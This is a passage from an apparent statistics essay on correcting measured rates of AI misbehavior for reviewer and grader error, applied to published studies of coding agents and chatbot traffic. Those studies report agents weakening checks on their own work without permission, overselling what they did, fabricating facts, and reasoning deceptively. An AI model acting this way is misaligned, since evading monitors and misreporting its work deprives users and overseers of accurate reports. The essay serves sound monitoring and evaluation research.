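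| Bad transcripts in the traffic | 800 | 200 |
| Transcripts reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 190 |
| Bad transcripts in the sample | 80 | about 1 |
| Correct flags | 64 | 0.8 |
| False flags | 49 | 50 |
| Weighted false flags | about 490 | about 9,500 |

The sample contains about 81 bad transcripts instead of 10, and 40% of the flags are correct instead of 7%. The weighted total is still 10,790 flags in a million transcripts, an apparent rate of 1.079%, the same as with random sampling, because weighting restores both correct and false flags to the numbers expected in the full set. About 95% of the weighted false flags come from the low-score group, where reviewers hardly ever see a bad transcript.

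Score-based sampling increases the random error because each false flag in the low-score group counts 190 times. Chance variation in the number of these flags moves the apparent rate by about 0.135 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for a simple random sample of the same size. If the team doesn't recheck flags, score-based sampling is counterproductive here.

Sampling by score works well when a panel rechecks the flags. The panel reads about 164 flags and confirms 65, which are then weighted. The estimate is 0.10% with a standard error of 0.024 percentage points, compared with 0.035 for random sampling with a recheck. The panel's errors matter as much as before, since wrongly confirming 5% of the false flags still raises the estimate to 0.16%. Most of that increase comes from two or three low-score transcripts, each of which adds 0.024 points. Low-score transcripts are therefore the best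 ones for the panel to read twice if it has time.

Reviewing only the high-score group would avoid heavy weights, but it would miss a fifth of the misbehavior in this example. It could also miss nearly all of a new kind of misbehavior that the classifier doesn't recognize.

The weights also apply to the calibration set. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 3% of clean high-score transcripts and 0.9% of clean low-score ones. The false-positive rate for the whole traffic is then about 1%. A team that measured this rate on the 10,000 sampled transcripts without the weights would get 1.9%, and its corrected misbehavior rate would be −1.1%.

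### Prediction-powered inference

Rechecking flags tells the team nothing about the transcripts that reviewers passed. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, instead uses reference labels for a random sample of all transcripts. It starts from the reviewers' flagged share and subtracts their average error on that sample:

estimate = flagged share of traffic − (flagged share of reference sample − bad share of reference sample)

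Suppose reviewers flag 5 of 500 random transcripts, and a panel then finds that all 500 are clean. The reviewers' average error is 1.00 percentage point, so subtracting it from their overall flag rate of 1.08% gives an estimate of 0.08%. This method doesn't use separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, or any division. It is unbiased at any sample size, as long as the reference sample comes from the same traffic with the same true rate.

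Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples its variance is smaller than that of the Rogan-Gladen estimator whenever the reviewers are imperfect but better than chance and the reference labels come from a random sample. A large part of the reason is that it avoids dividing by J. They also study a tuned version, called PPI++, that starts from the panel's own count and lets the reviewers adjust it:

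estimate = bad share of reference sample + λ × (flagged share of traffic − flagged share of reference sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the reviewers. The team chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues show that no well-behaved estimator using the same data has a smaller variance in large samples. The maximum-likelihood estimate from the section on Bayesian methods does equally well.

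The simulations used 2,000 items, of which 20 to 200 had human labels. The tuned method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the ordinary method's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. However, the lowest simulated true rate was 10%, and no judge had a specificity above 0.8.

The table applies the variance formulas from their paper to the running example's reviewers, with 10,000 traffic transcripts and 500 random reference labels. Standard errors are in percentage points.

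| Method | True rate 0.1% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Tuned version with the best λ | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Panel's labels alone | 0.14 | 1.34 |

At a true rate of 10%, all three methods beat the panel's labels alone. At 0.1%, two of them do worse than the panel's labels alone. The best λ there is about 0.07, close to the precision of 7%, because flags that are nearly always wrong should get very little weight. The tuned version is therefore almost the same as counting the panel's bad transcripts. The team also couldn't estimate the best λ, since 500 random transcripts usually contain no bad ones.

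Results on real data were similar for weak judges. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They kept 10% of the votes as reference labels and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for the tuned version.

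This clearly improves on Rogan-Gladen. But each reference set had 41 to 49 human votes, and applying the usual formula for a proportion to those votes alone gives an interval only about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts could add little information. In their ICML summary, Chen and colleagues describe the newer approach as "often, though not always, more reliable" for the same labeling budget. They don't test the case where the budget would be better spent without a judge.

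Lee and colleagues ask when the Rogan-Gladen estimator, with a judge labeling unlimited traffic, has a smaller variance than simply counting the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, it does only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 0.99, the range is about 1% to 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough for correction to beat counting human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. By the same condition, at a true rate of 0.1%, reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.80 would need a false-positive rate below about 0.05% for correction to beat counting human labels.

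### Dividing a label budget

A team that does use the Rogan-Gladen correction can choose how many of its calibration transcripts should be clean and how many bad. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive to make the interval as short as possible is, in the notation used here:

clean/bad ≈ ((1 − p)/p) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

In the running example, the rule gives 91.7 × 0.224, or about 20 clean transcripts for each bad one. Minimizing the variance formula directly gives about 250. The results differ mainly because the rule uses the apparent rate instead of the true rate, and here the apparent rate is eleven times higher.

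Raising the ratio of good to bad transcripts from 20 to 250 makes little difference in practice. With 550 labels, an even split gives a standard error of 0.76 percentage points from the calibration set. A ratio of 20 lowers that to 0.55, and a ratio of 250 lowers it to 0.54. But a ratio of 250 would leave the team with two bad transcripts, too few to notice if the reviewers were missing nearly everything, so 20 is the better choice.

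Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates for the rule from a pilot of about ten transcripts of each kind. Ten clean transcripts will usually contain no false flag. Their procedure adds the same imaginary transcripts to each group that the Lang-Reiczigel interval does, so it would estimate the false-positive rate as 1/12, or 8%. If reviewers caught 8 of the 10 bad transcripts, the procedure would call for 540 clean transcripts and 10 bad ones, which is a sensible split despite the poor estimate.

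Pinterest also plans its validation budgets around the number of clean items, as Dobi and colleagues report.

At this true rate, the correction needs many labels however they are split. A standard error of a third of the true rate, or 0.033 percentage points, is barely enough to distinguish 0.1% from zero. To get it, the variance formula implies that the team would need roughly 300,000 reviewed transcripts and another 300,000 known to be clean. Even with unlimited traffic, it would need about 140,000 clean ones. The table gives approximate requirements for the other methods, using the same reviewers and assuming that the panel makes no mistakes.

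| Method | Transcripts reviewed | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 300,000 | 300,000 known clean |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 190,000 | 190,000 random |
| Panel's labels alone | None | 9,000 random |
| Recheck of every flag | 11,000 | 120 flagged |
| Score-based sampling with a recheck | 5,200 | 85 flagged |

(The first method and the last two also need some known bad transcripts, about 50, to estimate the sensitivity. The last row assumes the classifier from the earlier example.)

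Reviewing flagged transcripts is a good use of the panel's time because about one in 14 is bad, compared with one in 1,000 random transcripts. But the estimate then depends entirely on the assumed sensitivity to account for bad transcripts that reviewers passed.

Random labels avoid this dependence. If a panel reads 500 random transcripts and finds no bad one, the true rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. This holds whatever the reviewers' error rates are, as long as the panel recognizes the misbehavior. This limit is lower than the one from the correction in the running example, where a one-sided Lang-Reiczigel interval has an upper limit of about 0.9% after 10,000 reviews and 550 calibration labels.

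If the panel spent its 500 labels on flagged transcripts instead, it could recheck every flag from about 46,000 transcripts. It would confirm about 37, with a standard error of about 0.018 percentage points. Rechecking flags is far more precise for a kind of misbehavior that reviewers know how to find.

But suppose the system also misbehaves in 1% of transcripts in a way that reviewers never notice and nobody thought to plant. The recheck would still give an estimate of about 0.10%. A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain about five of these cases, and a careful panel would have a good chance of spotting at least one.

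## The correction applied to published rates of AI misbehavior

Studies that publish a misbehavior rate rarely publish their reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, so anyone correcting the rate has to try several values and see how much the corrected rate changes. I calculated the corrected rates below myself, assuming a sensitivity of 0.80 unless I give another value.

### Severe monitor evasion in coding sessions

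Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* in August 2026. The paper's public sessions come from *SWE-chat*, a growing collection of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. The judge looked for overselling and also for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission. It marked a case as severe if the transcript contained strong evidence of serious consequences or flagrant misconduct.

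The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions, or about 95, and in 0.0% of 3,671 internal ones. (Transluce's conclusion gives 1.9% as the rate for all the transcripts, but the rate for both sets together is about 1.1%.)

To avoid false positives among the severe cases, Transluce tested drafts of the rubric on 100 random sessions, compared the judge's labels with a small hand-labeled set, and had a second model argue against each severe flag. These steps probably helped, but Transluce did not publish the final judge's sensitivity or specificity. The table shows what three possible specificities would imply for the public sessions.

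| Behavior | Flagged | Sp = 0.999 | Sp = 0.99 | Sp = 0.981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% | −0.1% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 18.3% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 43.3% | 42.7% | 42.0% |

A difference of less than two percentage points in specificity could determine whether the severe rates are slightly too low or entirely due to false positives. The rates for all cases change little over this range, and the correction raises them because missed cases outnumber false flags. The judge's specificity is probably lower for these broader categories because they include many borderline cases, but even a specificity of 0.95 would give corrected rates of about 13% for monitor evasion and 40% for overselling.

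Sensitivity matters more here than in the running example because the behavior is more common. With a specificity of 0.999, lowering the assumed sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50 raises the corrected rate of severe monitor evasion from 2.3% to 3.6%. The true sensitivity could well be that low, because the judge had to label a case not severe whenever the evidence was unclear. Transluce says that without the full codebase it often could not tell how much a skipped test mattered.

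### What the internal sessions suggest about false positives

A rounded rate of 0.0% means the judge flagged at most one of the 3,671 internal sessions as severe. Even if that flag was false, the judge's false-positive rate on those sessions was below about 0.13%, with 95% confidence. If the same limit applied to the public sessions, the corrected rate of severe monitor evasion would be between 2.2% and 2.4%, and nearly all the severe flags would be correct.

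There are good reasons to doubt that the false-positive rate for the internal sessions applies to the public ones. The judge found non-severe monitor evasion in 12.8% of public sessions, about 640, but in only 0.7% of internal ones, about 26. Non-severe cases are the ones a judge is most likely to mistake for severe. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of non-severe cases as severe and never makes this mistake with other sessions, we would expect about one false severe flag in the internal sessions, which is consistent with the result, and about 34 in the public ones. The false-positive rate would then be 0.04% for the internal sessions and 0.7% for the public ones, and the corrected public rate would be 1.5%.

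The internal sessions can't rule out a worse judge either. A judge that wrongly marked 10% of non-severe cases as severe would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging at most one internal session. With that judge, about 71 of the 95 public flags would be false, and the corrected rate would be 0.6%.

The two sets may also differ in the share of sessions where the behavior is possible. Transluce notes that many coding sessions require no monitoring or review, so the agent has nothing to evade. A judge should easily recognize these sessions as clean. If they were more common in Transluce's own work than in the public dataset, the internal result would overstate the judge's specificity on sessions with review rules.

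### One user with almost half the severe cases

A chart of severe monitor evasion by user shows 41 cases from one person, 6 each from two others, and one or two each from another 18. The cases total 76, not 95, and Transluce does not explain the difference. It suggests the first user had so many because their sessions contained explicit code review rules.

The usual 95% interval for 95 cases in 4,990 sessions runs from 1.5% to 2.3%. That is too narrow for developers in general, because it treats the sessions as independent. If the dataset had happened to leave out that one user, it would have contained 41 fewer severe cases. Resampling users instead of sessions would raise the standard error of the 76 cases from about 9 to about 42. (This ignores how many sessions each user contributed, which would probably reduce the figure somewhat.)

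Without that user, the flagged share would fall to between 0.7% and 1.1%, depending on whether the 19 cases missing from the chart belong to other users. At a specificity of 0.999, the corrected rate would be roughly 0.8% to 1.3%. At a specificity of 0.99, it would be between −0.4% and 0.1%, so the other users' severe cases could all be false positives.

The judge's mistakes may also be concentrated in this one user's sessions. If it misread one of the user's review rules, it could have repeated the mistake in dozens of sessions. An average specificity from a calibration set of other people's sessions would not reflect this. Transluce has published its raw data, so an outsider could recheck all 95 severe flags, starting with the 41 from this user, and replace the assumed specificity with a measured precision.

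I wouldn't use any of these corrections to compare the agents' underlying models. The judge found some monitor evasion in 16.0% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.0% of those with Opus 4.5, but people used the models for different tasks. Transluce says a reliable comparison would require giving the agents the same tasks.

### OpenAI's rates per 100,000 turns

The rates in Williams and colleagues' OpenAI study (June 2026) are much lower, so even a tiny false-positive rate matters. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. To forecast a new model's misbehavior, they removed the last reply from conversations with an older model, had the new model write another, and graded it. After the new model's release, they applied the same graders to its real conversations.

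For GPT-5.4, the graders' rates on real traffic ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns. The lowest rate was for reasoning that mentioned being in an evaluation, and the highest was for presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise. Half of the 20 categories had rates below 20 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues say they reused graders that OpenAI had previously validated for its system cards. They don't report a sensitivity or specificity for any of these graders in the paper or its appendices. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 (a specificity of 99.99%) would add about 10 false flags per 100,000 turns. The table shows how this rate, and one ten times lower, would affect five categories.

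| Category | Measured rate | No false positives | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 402.9 | 401.6 | 390.4 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 66.8 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | −7.9 |

(All rates are per 100,000 turns, and the last three columns give the corrected rate for each false-positive rate.)

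The negative corrected rate for self-harm shows that its grader's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 on this traffic. At 1 in 10,000, the grader would have raised about 70 false flags in 700,000 conversations, but it raised only about 26 flags in total.

Comparing GPT-5.4 with the other three releases provides a further check on false positives. The hate grader flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 turns by GPT-5 and 39.0 by GPT-5.4. If its false-positive rate is the same for both models, that rate can't be much above 11.4 per 100,000, so at least 70% of the GPT-5.4 flags must be correct. The check doesn't help with non-violent wrongdoing, because GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of the four models, and all 11.4 of its flags per 100,000 could be false.

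OpenAI would need to run a grader on about 300,000 clean conversations without a false flag to show directly that its false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000. Rechecking flags would take far less work, because the ten rarest categories produced only about 660 flags for GPT-5.4, few enough for people to read them all.

### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. This factor compares two sets of flagged shares. If the grader makes the same errors on both, its missed cases and false positives affect the comparison differently.

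If the grader produces no false positives, the forecast and observed rates each equal the corresponding true rate times the grader's sensitivity. Missed cases therefore don't affect the ratio between them, whether the grader catches 80% of the misbehavior or 8%. At 8%, a forecast could match the observed rate perfectly while both were less than a tenth of the true rate.

False positives pull the ratio toward one. Write π₁ for the true rate after release and π₂ for the true rate in the simulated conversations. The ratio that the graders produce is:

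outcome/forecast = (1 − Sp + J·π₁)/(1 − Sp + J·π₂)

Suppose the true rates are 20 and 5 per 100,000, so the forecast is too low by a factor of four. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the graders would flag 26 and 14 per 100,000, and the forecast would seem too low by a factor of only 1.9.

This could have happened in the hate category, where the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 per 100,000 and the outcome was 39.0, or 1.6 times the forecast. If 10 flags per 100,000 were false in both the forecast and the outcome, the true rates would be 15.1 and 29.0, and the ratio would be 1.9.

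The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the outcome was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. False positives can account for at most 1.7 per 100,000 in the forecast, the total flagged. But even one false positive per 100,000 in both rates would mean that the true rates differed by a factor of about 49 instead of 21.

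Forecasts of whether a behavior will become more or less common are more reliable because equal error rates leave the expected order unchanged, as with rankings of systems. The simulation predicted the correct direction for 12 of the 13 disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so for 7.

However, shared false positives also make different models look more alike, which favors a simple forecast that rates won't change from one model to the next. This may partly explain why the simulation didn't beat that forecast overall for GPT-5.4, although many of the model's true rates may also have changed little.

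The same issue affects a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and one GPT-5 judge graded both these replies and the real traffic. They estimated rates as low as 0.001%, or one flag in 100,000 replies. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise that one flag on average even if the model never misbehaved.

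Sheahan and Carroll tested whether their choice of judge affected a ranking of 15 models from four companies. When they replaced the judge with OpenAI's o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but two judges with high false-positive rates could also produce similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll mention the risk of a judge "marking its own homework", and because both judges were OpenAI models, the test can't rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's style.

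They also had the judge work without the models' private reasoning, as an outside evaluator normally would. The average forecast error across the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The judge's error rates for that category probably depend on whether it can read the reasoning, so a calibration set that includes reasoning would be a poor basis for correcting rates measured without it.

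### Assuming that an audit finds everything

Besides measuring known kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds and found none. Williams and colleagues concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. They assumed that their audit would find any behavior that appeared at least ten times, and a behavior that common would almost certainly appear that often in 700,000 conversations.

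The limit depends on the audit's assumed sensitivity. If the audit recognized each case half the time and needed ten recognized cases to identify a new behavior, the limit would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it recognized one case in ten, the limit would be 29 per 100,000, and if it could not recognize the behavior at all, there would be no limit.

The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before the model's release. The authors call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

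### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (June 2026) gives an example of sensitivity close to zero. The study used test conversations, in English and Mandarin, with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the automated pass-or-fail gate passed all 100 conversations, but people reading the transcripts confirmed 23 defects.

The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't help when the observed rate p is 0. It gives zero for any sensitivity above zero if specificity is perfect, and a negative rate if specificity is imperfect.

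An upper limit on the true rate π can still be useful if the sensitivity Se is known. With perfect specificity, the chance of no flags in 100 conversations is (1 − Se·π)¹⁰⁰. This chance is at least 5% when Se·π is at most 2.95%, so the 95% upper limit on π is 2.95% divided by Se.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.7% |
| 0.22 | 13% |
| 0.10 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 59% |
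| 0.03 or less | 100% |

The gate caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, so with 95% confidence its sensitivity for defects of this kind is below about 13%. For defects in the quality of the agent's answers, zero is the most likely value, because the gate did not use the judge's quality scores. With zero sensitivity and no false positives, the gate would flag nothing however many conversations were bad, so running it on more conversations would provide no further information.

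Any estimate therefore has to come from the human labels. The 23 defects alone don't give a rate, because one conversation can contain several. In a separate check, two people independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's results. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8.

The second reader found 8 of the 15 defective conversations that the first reader found, which suggests that the second reader catches about 53% of them, if the two readers missed defects independently and all their findings were real. The second reader found 9 in total, so about 17 of the 80 conversations would be defective, or 21%. The true rate would be higher if some defects were hard for both readers to see.

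The judge's notes on suspected bugs, mentioned earlier, also give an apparent rate, 57%. *Catching One in Five* treats these notes as evidence that the judge often noticed the defects. But if the true rate was about 21%, even a judge that caught every defect would have had to write false notes on about 45% of the clean conversations to reach 57%. The study did not measure the notes' specificity, so they may be weaker evidence of the judge's ability to find defects than the paper suggests.

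Whatever the true rate was in these tests, it wouldn't apply to real customers, because the test program was designed to generate many long, complicated orders, which produce more of the defects that the gate misses.

### A rate published with the monitor's precision and recall

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card provides more of the figures needed for a correction. OpenAI's deception monitor had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% on a test dataset. According to a summary of the card by AEI, a US think tank, the monitor found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5-thinking.

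If the precision on real traffic was also 81%, the corrected rates would be 4.6% and 2.0%, almost the same as the published ones. If instead the sensitivity and false-positive rate were the same on real traffic as on the test dataset, the correction would depend on the share of deceptive conversations in that dataset.

| Deceptive share of test dataset | Implied false-positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, GPT-5-thinking |
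|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | −0.1% |

If half the dataset was deceptive, the implied false-positive rate would be almost 20%. If the same rate held on real traffic, the monitor would have flagged at least that share of responses. It flagged far fewer, so its false-positive rate would have to be much lower on real traffic than on the dataset. The number of deceptive and honest conversations in the dataset would show which row applies.

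The system card for GPT-5.5 shows how a grader's false-positive rate can change with the model. On a set of difficult prompts, the share of responses that OpenAI's grader marked as hateful rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that requests to translate text containing disallowed content caused the increase, and that translating such text doesn't violate its policies. GPT-5.5 may have been more willing to translate it. A correction that used GPT-5.4's false-positive rate for both models would have treated the whole increase as real.
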